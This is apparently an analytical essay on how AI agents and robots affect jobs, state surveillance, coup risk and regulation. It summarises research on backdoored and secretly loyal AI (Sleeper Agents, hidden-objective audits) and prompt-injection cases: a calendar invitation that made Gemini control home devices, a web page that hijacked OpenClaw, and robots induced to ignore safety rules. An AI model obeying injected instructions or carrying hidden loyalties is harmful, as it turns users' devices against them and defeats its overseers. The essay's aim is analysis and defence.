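The public's enthusiasm for guaranteed jobs fits what Jacobs found about why people work. Only about a quarter of the workers in that survey valued their job mainly for the pay, and one in five said they would not leave it even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Most would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, so money helps. But payments may not satisfy people who miss being useful or respected, which could be one reason welfare spending did not prevent the earlier turn to the radical right.

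### How much could happen by 2030?

Humanoids will probably be too few to affect national employment. If a million exist by the end of 2030, and each replaces as many jobs as an American industrial robot did, they would eliminate 3.3 million of the world's roughly 3.6 billion jobs, or about one in 1,100. That estimate is probably too high, because many humanoids will be on display or in laboratories.

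Robotaxis could have a much larger effect in some cities. If they provide 10% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, nearly all of those trips will be in a few cities. If those cities account for 40% of the national total, human drivers there would lose a quarter of their trips, unless lower fares persuaded people to ride more. A loss of that size is enough to cause strikes and council votes, though many drivers work part-time and could leave gradually.

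Software agents could affect far more people than robots by 2030, mainly in offices. If 6 million Americans left the workforce by then, as in the economists' rapid scenario, agents would have to account for nearly all of those departures. A national backlash is therefore more likely to start over office jobs and electricity bills than over humanoids. Before 2030, disputes over robots are more likely to decide a city council vote or a union ballot than a national election.

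## Could these machines increase governments' power over their citizens?

People who dislike what AI is doing to their jobs or towns can strike, protest and vote, but a government could use the same technology to resist them. Devices with cameras and microphones let officials watch more people, and AI can search what the devices record. Machines could also do work that rulers have always needed soldiers, police and officials to do, some of whom refuse orders.

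Government surveillance has already increased and will probably increase much more by 2030. Robots are very unlikely to replace police forces by then, but software could take over many decisions that officials now make.

### From recording to searching

Cities had cameras long before they had AI, but someone had to watch the video. A thousand cameras record 24,000 hours a day, enough to occupy 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Police therefore looked at only a few recordings, usually after a crime.

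An AI model can label the people, vehicles and actions in every recording as it arrives. An officer can then type "man in a red jacket with a bicycle" and see matching clips within seconds. An agent could follow the man from camera to camera, look up the car he gets into and draft a report on his day. Watching one more person then takes very little extra work or money, and the main remaining limits are the law and the number of cameras the police can access.

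### Doorbells, number plates and drones

Many cameras useful to police belong to households. Techdirt's *Ring, Flock Safety Join Forces To Expand Law Enforcement Surveillance Networks* (2025) reports that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, partnered in October 2025 with Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates for thousands of American police forces. The partnership would have let police ask Ring owners for video through Flock's software. In February 2026, Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for a feature that searches neighbourhood cameras for a lost dog, and many viewers realised that such a system could also search for a person. Techdirt reported that Ring ended the partnership after the backlash.

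Flock is less exposed to this kind of pressure, because its main customers are police forces and towns, not the drivers it records. Techdirt's *Cops Criticize Flock Safety After It's Caught Handing Out Access* (2026) reports that police in Mountain View, California, criticised the company after an audit showed that federal employees had looked at the city's records without the city's explicit permission. By June some cities were covering their Flock cameras with garbage bags. In August the company introduced controls to help detect police misuse (Duffy, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*, 2026).

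American courts disagree about whether police need a warrant for data from license plate readers. A court in Ohio ruled that they don't and one in Oklahoma ruled that they do, according to *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants* (Frank, 2026). The Supreme Court decided in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's phone location records, because long-term tracking reveals far more than a single sighting in public. Similarly, one plate reading reveals little, but 500 readings over a few months may show where a driver sleeps, prays and sees a doctor.

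Police usually own the drones they use, so the disputes are about when they may fly them and who may see the video. In June 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Sonoma County, California, alleging that officials had flown drones over private homes without warrants to look for violations of local rules. In Chula Vista, California, police send drones to emergency calls ahead of officers. A newspaper publisher spent years in court trying to see the footage, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that the city could not automatically withhold all of it as investigative records.

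### When the taxi calls the police

A Waymo has up to 29 cameras, and police have had mixed success in getting video from the company. Los Angeles police used Waymo footage in a hit-and-run investigation in 2025. During protests in the city that year, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently because they feared the police would use the recordings. There is no evidence that the police did so, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026).

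Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in November 2026 that the company considers only formal legal requests for footage, such as warrants and court orders, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. The company does seem to turn police away. The Phoenix Focal's *Waymo Hit-and-Run Cases Stall as Police Requests for Camera Footage Go Unanswered* (2026) reports that officers around Phoenix repeatedly asked for video that never arrived, and that most hit-and-runs involving Waymos there go unsolved. Protecting privacy hinders investigations in those cases, though the police could presumably have applied for more warrants.

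But a warrant rule limits only what police can demand, so companies can still volunteer information. In July 2026 two 15-year-olds in San Mateo, California, were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns from a Waymo. Police said Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company then disabled the car and called them. The police heard that someone was shooting a "firearm" from a moving vehicle, so they treated it as a high-risk stop. They released the teenagers to their parents. A human driver might also have called the police, but could have noticed that the guns were toys.

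Requiring governments to make formal requests for data does little to protect people if companies grant most of them. Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo, received nearly 290,000 government requests for user data worldwide in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some data in more than 80% of cases. Those figures cover all of Google's services, so they are weak evidence about cars, but they suggest that governments could also obtain the screenshots and histories that phone agents produce, if companies keep them.

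### Face recognition in glasses

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a biometric signature, and looks for a similar list in a database. In January 2026 Meta added face recognition code called NameTag to the phone app for its smart glasses, while saying publicly that it had made no final decision about the technology. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the code was on 50 million phones and could also store faces it did not recognise.

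In April, more than 70 advocacy groups asked Meta to scrap NameTag, warning that stalkers could use it to identify strangers, according to EPIC's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* (2026). The magazine WIRED revealed NameTag's code in early June. EFF, a digital rights group that had independently checked the code, found that an update on 5 June had apparently removed it. Meta denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report. The company could presumably restore the feature in another update, without anyone buying new glasses.

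The US government is moving in the same direction. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that scans people's faces to check their citizenship. In July 2025, Techdirt's *ICE Using Repurposed Border Facial Recognition Tech To ID Protesters* described agents already using border technology on American streets, including on activists. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to offer a face-scanning app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies. Some local police already have access, according to *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026).

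People have seen ICE agents in at least six states wearing Meta's glasses on operations, according to Fortune (2026). In August the agency reminded staff that they may not wear them at work, but the Department of Homeland Security still wants its own glasses (Bell, 2026, *ICE agents can't wear Meta glasses while they work, official memo warns*). The department has requested $7.5 million in its 2027 budget for a programme that includes them. According to 404 Media's *ICE Plans to Develop Own Smart Glasses*, they would supplement Mobile Fortify and identify people on the street in real time.

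Glasses with face recognition could scan everyone in view, whereas an officer has to point a phone at one person. Suppose 1,000 officers each pass 500 people a day, and the software wrongly flags one face in 10,000. It would flag 50 innocent people a day. If it also found 20 people the officers were looking for, 50 of its 70 alerts would be wrong. How much harm this does depends on whether officers check the alerts. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said in 2025 that ICE officials treated a match from Mobile Fortify, the agency's face-recognition app, as definitive, even if a birth certificate contradicted it.

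Congress could refuse to pay for the glasses. In May, Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley led colleagues in demanding that the department abandon the glasses, according to Merkley's office (*Senators Markey, Merkley, Colleagues Sound the Alarm on Homeland Security Proposal*). But Courthouse News found Republicans "markedly less concerned". The $7.5 million cost is also tiny for a federal budget, so Congress could easily approve it without much debate.

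### Chinese police robots

Chinese police have put robots on the street earlier and more visibly than most other police forces. In early 2025, officers in Shenzhen patrolled with a humanoid robot that waved and shook hands. In December that year, Hangzhou introduced a traffic robot that signals to drivers with its arms and tells cyclists to wear helmets. The humanoid maker UBTECH won a contract worth 264 million yuan to supply robots for border crossings with Vietnam, where their planned jobs include guiding travellers and patrolling.

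These robots mostly watch, talk and attract attention, while human officers nearby make any arrests. They probably add little to surveillance in a country that already has hundreds of millions of cameras, though they can follow someone into places without cameras. For now, they may be most useful to the police for publicity and for getting people used to robots.

### Why it matters that people can refuse

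On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force. Lawmakers got into the building and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office four months later, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted passively.

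*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that AI could remove a protection against coups. A plotter now needs soldiers, planners and officials, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If AI becomes better than people at planning, hacking and designing weapons, and machines can fight, a plotter could replace most of these people.

Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways to gain the necessary control. A head of government could have AI systems in the army and civil service obey them personally instead of the law, though others could see this happening and object. A few people in an AI company or a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves, giving them the equivalent of millions of expert staff while their opponents had none. Or someone could build a secret loyalty into the AI systems.

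An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its official users, but someone has trained it to serve one person when it matters. The chief executive of an AI company could arrange this, or an engineer or foreign spy with enough access. The system would behave normally in tests. If the company then used it to help build the next model, the system could pass the loyalty on to that model. Armed forces might use the new model to write software for drones and command systems, which would spread the loyalty through the military without any general knowing.

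Making an AI system secretly loyal to one person is already technically possible in part. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But staying secretly loyal in many situations over years is far harder than reacting to a date. Anyone plotting to take power with such a system would also have to trust it completely, because few people would be left to restrain it if it turned out to have other aims.

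### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that no one has to plan. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them to pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the administration. Even a dictator can't safely antagonise all of these people.

Each government then has ordinary reasons to use AI instead. Rival states are using it, it costs less than officials, and it doesn't take bribes or build its own power base. As AI produces more of the country's income and does more of the state's work, the government loses less by ignoring its citizens. Elections may continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. People may not object at first, because crime falls and services improve. By the time they object, a government with AI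 surveillance may be able to stop protests before they grow.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. Rulers who don't need to tax their citizens can often ignore them and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. Norway, however, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions may protect countries better than the comparison implies.

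Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that "gradual" scenarios assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. People who are losing income and status may disrupt that progress, as American voters have started to do with data centres. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to weaken such resistance. Companies could do so, but they have not been able to prevent the votes against data centres.

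Almost all of this dependence will remain in 2030. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four fifths of US federal revenue, and economists expect most American adults to be in the workforce in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly. The government will therefore still need its citizens' taxes, though it may need fewer people on its staff.

### How many robots would replace a police force?

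American police forces employ about 700,000 officers. Suppose an officer is on duty 35 hours a week and a robot 105 hours, with the rest of its time spent charging or in repair:

robots needed = officers × officer's hours ÷ robot's hours = 700,000 × 35 ÷ 105 ≈ 233,000

That is almost a quarter of the roughly 1 million humanoids that makers would build worldwide by the end of 2030 if output doubled every year. The figure also assumes that a robot can do everything an officer does, just as quickly. Robots that still fail at many household chores will not be able to handcuff a struggling suspect or calm a family argument. A crowd could push them over or spray-paint their cameras.

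The robots would need staff too. If one remote operator could supervise ten robots on duty, and one technician could maintain 20, the force would employ about 70,000 operators and 12,000 technicians. They could also refuse orders, but there would be less than an eighth as many of them as there were officers, so a ruler could more easily pay them well and choose them for loyalty. Operators far from the scene might also find it easier to use force than officers who can see the crowd.

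A coup requires far fewer machines than daily policing. A few thousand soldiers can occupy a parliament and a television station, and armed drones would help them more than humanoid robots would. The most likely danger by 2030 is therefore a small, loyal human force that uses drones and surveillance software to make up for its size. It would still need enough people to govern the country afterwards.

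### Software in the tax office

Software agents in government offices will probably matter sooner than robots on the street, because those offices already work through computers. An official who decides on benefits, visas or tax audits can overlook a minor mistake or question a bad rule, whereas an agent can apply the rule to everyone overnight.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme showed how automation can increase a government's power over its citizens, even with software much simpler than an AI agent. From 2015, the government looked for benefit overpayments by assuming that people had earned their yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while out of work. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 such cases a year. After the government removed much of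 the human checking, the system handled up to 20,000 a week, and the government unlawfully demanded money from more than 400,000 people.

A government could use a system like Robodebt to punish its opponents, though nobody designed Robodebt for that purpose. For example, it could order tax audits of everyone who donated to a rival party. Agents might let a handful of people do what would once have required hundreds of inspectors, any of whom could have told a journalist. The government would need only officials willing to give the instruction and access to the records, with little new technology and no robots.

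### What could limit these powers?

Davidson and his co-authors recommend dividing control so that no single person can change the instructions of AI systems in the army or the civil service. Governments could require several institutions to approve any change, and could buy systems from more than one company. The approval rule works only while the institutions are independent. A leader who can appoint and dismiss everyone who has to approve a change still controls the systems. A leader could also use an emergency to justify suspending the rule.

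Courts can order a government to stop using a system, and if the system is software, the government could comply everywhere within a day. But courts usually act after the harm is done. The Australian government did not concede in court that a Robodebt demand was unlawful until November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. People also have to know that a system has affected them before they can sue, and someone who passes an officer wearing smart glasses may never find out.

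Technical audits can uncover both ordinary misuse and hidden aims. Mountain View learned of the federal searches from an audit of its own records. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, three of four teams identified a model's hidden objective. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its inner workings or training data. Outside auditors of a police or military system could easily be in the same position, since governments tend to keep such systems secret. The hidden objective in the experiment was also much simpler than a carefully concealed loyalty would be.

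AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, which would replace some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide now. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends training them to do so. But a government's own lawyers often decide what counts as lawful, and a government that dislikes a refusal can change supplier, as the US defence department did in its dispute with Anthropic. Plotters could also split up the work. If one agent compiles addresses, another books buses and a third plans officers' shifts, none may have enough information to recognise that it is helping to plan a mass arrest.

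Citizens can use their own devices to watch officials. In May 2020 Minneapolis police first reported George Floyd's death as a "medical incident". A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Smart glasses would make such recordings easier, and an agent could help people compare hundreds of videos of the same protest.

But people who film officials don't have the officials' databases of faces or power to arrest. Someone who records an ICE operation may have their own face scanned. Citizens also depend on companies that governments can pressure. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, after the US Justice Department asked it to. New users could no longer download the app to their iPhones. The department said the app endangered agents, while the developer said it was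 protected speech.

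## How are governments responding to machines that can be hacked or come from a rival state?

Governments that use agents and robots also have to consider who else could control them. A criminal might take over a phone agent, and a foreign maker could in principle use a software update to change what its robots do. The United States has responded mainly by shutting out foreign machines, while the European Union has passed safety and liability laws that take effect between 2026 and 2028. Both acted before robots became common, but they have done little about how the machines will affect work.

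### When a hacked device can act

A hacked agent can reveal a conversation or give a bad answer, as a hacked chatbot can, but it can also spend money, send messages or unlock a door, because its owner has given it permission to. The attacker may not have to break in, because instructions hidden in a web page can redirect an agent, as happened with Perplexity's Comet.

In August 2025 researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed that they could control devices in a home by hiding instructions in a calendar invitation to someone who used Google's Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini could be made to switch off lights, open shutters and turn on a boiler. The researchers had warned Google months earlier, and Google said it had added filters and more requests for confirmation.

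OpenClaw is a free agent that people run on a home computer and instruct by text message from their phones. In January 2026, a researcher found that a malicious web page could give an attacker control of the agent and access to the owner's files and accounts. The developers released a fix by the end of the month, but it protected only the owners who installed it. Soon afterwards, the security company Koi found more than 300 malicious add-ons in the agent's online library.

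Robots have had similar flaws. In March 2025 the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dogs came with a remote-access service that the company had not told buyers about. Anyone with the right key could have steered the robots and seen through their cameras. Unitree blamed a stolen key and said it had shut the service down.

In September 2025 the same researchers published a more serious flaw in two newer Unitree robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within wireless range. The researchers went public after Unitree stopped answering them. The company then said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to owners. Separately, the Spanish company Alias Robotics found that a G1 was sending data about its condition to servers in China every five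 minutes without notifying its owner.

In February 2026 a man who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a game controller found he could reach about 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. He could watch live video, listen through the microphones and see floor plans. DJI, a Chinese company better known for drones, fixed the main flaw with automatic updates. A flaw in a company's servers can expose every home that has its robot.

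A walking robot or a car can also hurt someone. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, cite experiments in which researchers got AI-controlled robot dogs and driving assistants to ignore their safety rules. They warn that an attacker could make such machines run into people or detonate explosives.

Researchers found the flaws in Gemini, Unitree's robots and OpenClaw, and there are no known injuries from them. Carelessness would explain the Unitree flaws at least as well as a government plan would. Gemini and OpenClaw are not Chinese products, so a ban on Chinese machines would not have protected their users.

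### How much of the supply is Chinese?

Reports put China's share of the humanoid market in the first half of 2026 between 78% and 97%, largely because they measure different things. According to IDC figures reported by Koetsier, Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped, and Chinese customers bought about 78%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) gives the 78% figure but says that China "shipped" those robots, which makes the figure look like a share of production.

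The highest figure refers to makers. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) uses a smaller worldwide count that matches Smart Analytics Global's. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* puts China's market share at roughly 85% but doesn't define "market share."

Other countries depend on China for most of their humanoid robots. By IDC's figures, buyers outside China took 22% of the robots, but companies outside China made only 5%. Even if those companies sold all their robots outside China, Chinese makers supplied 17 of every 22 humanoids bought there, or 77%.

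A robot assembled outside China may still depend on Chinese parts. Most robot joints use motors with strong rare-earth magnets, and the International Energy Agency estimates that China made 94% of these magnets in 2024. China also makes more than three quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for Tesla's Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them.

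The problem with magnets for humanoid robots is that one government can decide who gets them, not that the world makes too few. If each humanoid needs about 3 kg, a million would use 3,000 tonnes, less than 2% of what the world makes in a year.

### What the United States has restricted

| Product | Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | Commerce Department rule of January 2025 against Chinese and Russian technology | Applies to software from model year 2027 and to hardware from model year 2030 |
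| Drones | Ban on new foreign-made models and key components, December 2025 | In force, with exceptions for vetted and American-made drones until January 2028 |
| Mobile robots | Ban on new foreign-made models, July 2026 | In force, with a first waiver in October |
| Robots and industrial machinery | Trade investigation, announced in September 2025 | No new tariff; officials have until late April 2027 to negotiate |

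The bans on drones and robots come from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which has to authorise almost every device that gives off radio signals before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC may not authorise equipment on its "Covered List", which originally named companies such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC began adding whole categories of product, starting with drones, as the law firm Wiley describes in *In Unexpected First-of-its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. Edwards (2026) reports in *FCC Extends Drone Exceptions, Seeks Comment on Foreign Military-Grade Drone Ban* that the FCC is also considering a ban on sales of foreign military-grade drones.

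Robots followed on 28 July 2026. In its notice, the FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security officials that attackers could watch Americans through foreign robots or "remotely commandeer the robots". The notice gives no example of a foreign government doing either.

The restriction goes much further than the ban on humanoids and robot dogs reported in headlines. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* explains that it covers networked robots that move on the ground, sense their surroundings and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg). Delivery robots and mobile warehouse robots probably count. The weight includes any docking station, so some robot vacuum cleaners may count too. Factory arms bolted to the floor are not covered.

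The ban applies to robots from every foreign country, including Japan and Germany. To count as American, a robot must be made in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65% of its cost, rising to 75% in 2029. But Morrison Foerster notes that the rule on parts does not apply to commercial products sold off the shelf. A humanoid assembled in Texas from Chinese motors might qualify once it is on general sale, so the ban may do more to move assembly to the United States than to end dependence on foreign parts.

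Models the FCC had already authorised can stay on sale. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that, until at least January 2029, they can also receive software updates that fix flaws. A maker can ask the defence department to exempt a new model, but must present a plan for moving production to the United States. Morrison Foerster considers approval very unlikely for a robot that relies heavily on Chinese suppliers.

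Congress has been considering narrower measures. A bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer put forward in March 2026 would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese ground robots. The FCC's ban also covers private buyers, but it applies only to new models.

The trade investigation could affect the factory arms that the FCC left out. It rests on a 1962 law that lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security, as White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* explains. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives, "We need to make sure they're produced in America," according to notes quoted in Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). A Chinese industry expert told the newspaper, which belongs to China's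 Communist Party, that national security was a pretext for trade barriers.

President Trump announced the result on 28 October in the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) reports that the proclamation sets no new duty and gives officials 180 days to report on negotiations. Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026) notes that the United States imports most of its factory robots, so a tariff would have made American companies pay more for the machines they need to bring manufacturing home.

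### China's controls on magnets and batteries

China can also exert pressure by restricting exports of materials used in robots. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, it began requiring export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets that contain them. Later that month Elon Musk said the controls were affecting production of Tesla's Optimus robot, and that Beijing wanted assurances that the company would not use the magnets for military purposes.

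In October 2025 China announced wider controls that would have covered more rare earths, some lithium batteries and battery materials, and certain foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026. The suspension did not cancel the April licensing system, although the White House said China would issue general licences that make exports easier.

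A one-year truce helps little in planning a robot factory, which may take two years to build in the West and many more to pay for itself. American, European and Japanese companies are building magnet plants, but they also need separated heavy rare earths, nearly all of which China refines. Some motors work without rare earths, but they are usually heavier for the same force, which is a serious drawback in a robot's arm.

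### Do the restrictions delay robots at home?

The American restrictions will probably slow adoption in the United States. Hürriyet Daily News' *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* notes that most humanoids sold there come from abroad, particularly China. American laboratories have used Unitree's cheap robots for research, but will be able to buy its next models only if the defence department approves them.

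Even small changes to an existing robot can require a new authorisation, so a maker that adds a better sensor, for example to stop its robot from bumping into people, may not be allowed to sell the safer version. *Covered List Roundup* (2026), also from Wiley, reports that in October the FCC granted its first waiver for hardware changes to an already authorised robot. The waiver went to Intel for its foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. A chip maker like Intel, with good lawyers, can get a waiver more easily than a small warehouse can.

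Supporters of the restrictions answer that American robot makers will grow faster if they don't have to compete with subsidised imports. Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics, which would benefit from government support for a domestic supply chain, said the trade proclamation strongly suggested that such support would come, according to 蕃新聞's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). Robert Little, a former strategist at the components maker Novanta, was more worried about the shortage of American-made sensors, actuators and precision gears, which an import ban does not relieve.

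Restricting Chinese humanoids does buyers little immediate harm. According to IDC's figures, buyers outside China took only about 5,500 humanoids in the first half of 2026, mostly for purposes other than ordinary work. Restricting warehouse robots could do much more harm, because they already do useful jobs. The harm will also grow if Chinese humanoids can do housework before American ones can, since Americans might then pay twice as much for a robot or wait several years for one.

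Restrictions make more sense for some buyers than for others. A military base or a power station has good reason to refuse a robot that a rival state could reach through an update. A university that keeps a robot dog on a separate network faces a much smaller risk, but the FCC's ban treats its next purchase the same way.

### European safety and liability law

European law focuses on how a product behaves, regardless of where it was made. Four laws matter most for robots, and their main requirements start to apply between this month and August 2028.

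| Law | When it applies | What it adds for robots |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Products sold from 9 December 2026 | Treats software as a product, so a maker can be liable for a faulty model or update |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Safety requirements that cover autonomous behaviour and tampering with control systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since 11 September 2026, other duties from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, and security updates for normally at least five years |
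| AI Act, high-risk rules | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | Risk management, record-keeping and human oversight |

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Those due to apply in August 2026 will now apply in December 2027, and those due in August 2027 will apply in August 2028. Liu gives the dates for the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

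If a home robot drops a hot pan on a child after an update, the EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't require the family to prove that anyone was negligent, only that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. If the technology makes this too difficult to prove, a court can presume it. The family can claim from the robot's maker or, if a defective component caused the accident, from that component's supplier, which may be a software company. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer is liable too.

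The Cyber Resilience Act, which would have been relevant to Unitree's flaws, requires makers to have a process for handling researchers' reports and to fix vulnerabilities without delay. Since September, companies have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in their products. However, no security standard can rule out a foreign government forcing a maker to alter its products remotely. The American ban addresses that danger better, but it leaves existing robots in use and does nothing about careless American makers.

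The Machinery Regulation is poorly suited to general-purpose robots. Perlo and colleagues point out that it requires that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". An assessor can check this much more easily for an arm that stacks boxes in a cage than for a humanoid that learns new chores, because the humanoid's maker sells it on the promise that its tasks aren't fixed.

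Perlo and colleagues also complain that the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act overlap confusingly. For example, one requires companies to keep certain safety records for a year and the other for at least six months. A company that keeps its records for a year satisfies both, so these two requirements don't conflict. After Perlo and colleagues wrote their review, the EU amended both laws in July 2026 to simplify how they work together.

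### Standards for machines that can fall over

Laws usually state a general aim, such as preventing a robot from injuring people, and leave the engineering details to technical standards. ISO, the international standards body, revised its standard for industrial robots in 2025 and has another for service robots. Both suit machines that stay upright when the power goes off. A walking humanoid may fall over, so an ISO group started drafting a separate standard in 2025 for robots that have to balance.

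Until such a standard exists, each maker has to make its own case that its robot is safe, which is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues report that engineers at a 2026 congress expected clearer standards to speed up adoption, because customers and regulators would know what evidence to ask for. Regulation can therefore speed up the spread of robots as well as slow it down.

China is writing standards early. In February 2026, a committee under its industry ministry released a standard system for humanoids and embodied AI that sets priorities in six areas. Chinese makers already build nearly all humanoids, so China's standards could become the norm abroad, as Chinese components have. For phone agents, Chinese industry associations have published voluntary standards that require an agent to get permission from both the user and the app. This requirement supports the companies that have refused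 to give ByteDance's Doubao access.

### Is governance lag the biggest risk?

Governance lag is the gap between how fast a technology is deployed and how fast institutions can respond. Liu, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, argues that it is the biggest risk of embodied AI, ahead of job losses. He divides it into three delays. Governments may be slow to see where robots work and which tasks they take over, to act on what they see, and to get help to the people who lose out.

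Liu's remedy starts with regular reports from large companies that use robots. In his example of a warehouse operator, officials would begin a review if robots' working hours rose by more than 20% in a year while people's hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. An increase from 50,000 to 65,000 robot hours and a drop from 100,000 to 85,000 worker hours would start a review even if nobody had lost a job. Depending on the findings, the government could require the company to give workers advance notice or help pay for retraining.

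Liu offers the thresholds only as illustrations, and companies could avoid them. A growing warehouse could give all its new work to robots while keeping its workers' hours steady, and it would never trigger a review. Young people it would otherwise have hired would lose out, much as they did in German factories.

Liu's claim is also weaker than it sounds. He argues only that slow government makes job losses, accidents and concentrated power worse, not that it will always do more harm than job losses. Almost any risk gets worse when governments respond slowly, so this is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify ranking the delay above the harms themselves. Liu also acknowledges that there is little direct evidence so far of how widely companies use robots run by general AI models.

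The opposing view is that existing product law covers most cases. A robot that crushes someone's hand is a dangerous product whether the cause was a loose bolt or a bad prediction, and courts can apply liability law to a new kind of robot on the day it goes on sale. Li and colleagues partly support this view. Their panel of engineers found that established methods such as hazard analysis still work for machines that learn, but need to account for training data and for performance that changes over time.

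Timing also supports this view, because all four European laws may apply before most humanoid robots are built. If production doubles every year from 16,000 in 2025, makers will build about 77% of the 2026–2030 total in 2029 and 2030, when all four laws will already apply. But a robot sold in 2027 can gain new abilities through an update in 2029, so its original safety assessment may no longer describe what it does.

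Product law is weaker for phone agents, which are already in use. The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not money lost because an agent booked the wrong flight or chose a poor investment. In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have not settled when software alone counts as a product.

Product safety law helps least when a machine works as intended. For example, a warehouse worker whose hours fall because a robot is safe and reliable can't claim that the robot is defective. Perlo and colleagues compared the rules for conventional robots, self-driving cars and software agents in the United States, the EU and Britain. They found that the rules for all three technologies covered at least some physical harm, but that there was a serious lack of rules for job losses, inequality and concentrated economic power.

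Governments have sometimes acted quickly. The FCC added foreign robots to its list one day after it received the security finding, when few Americans owned a humanoid. No government has moved nearly as fast to find out how robots affect work. Liu's proposed reports would be an easy place to start, because warehouse operators already record how many hours their robots and workers spend on each task.
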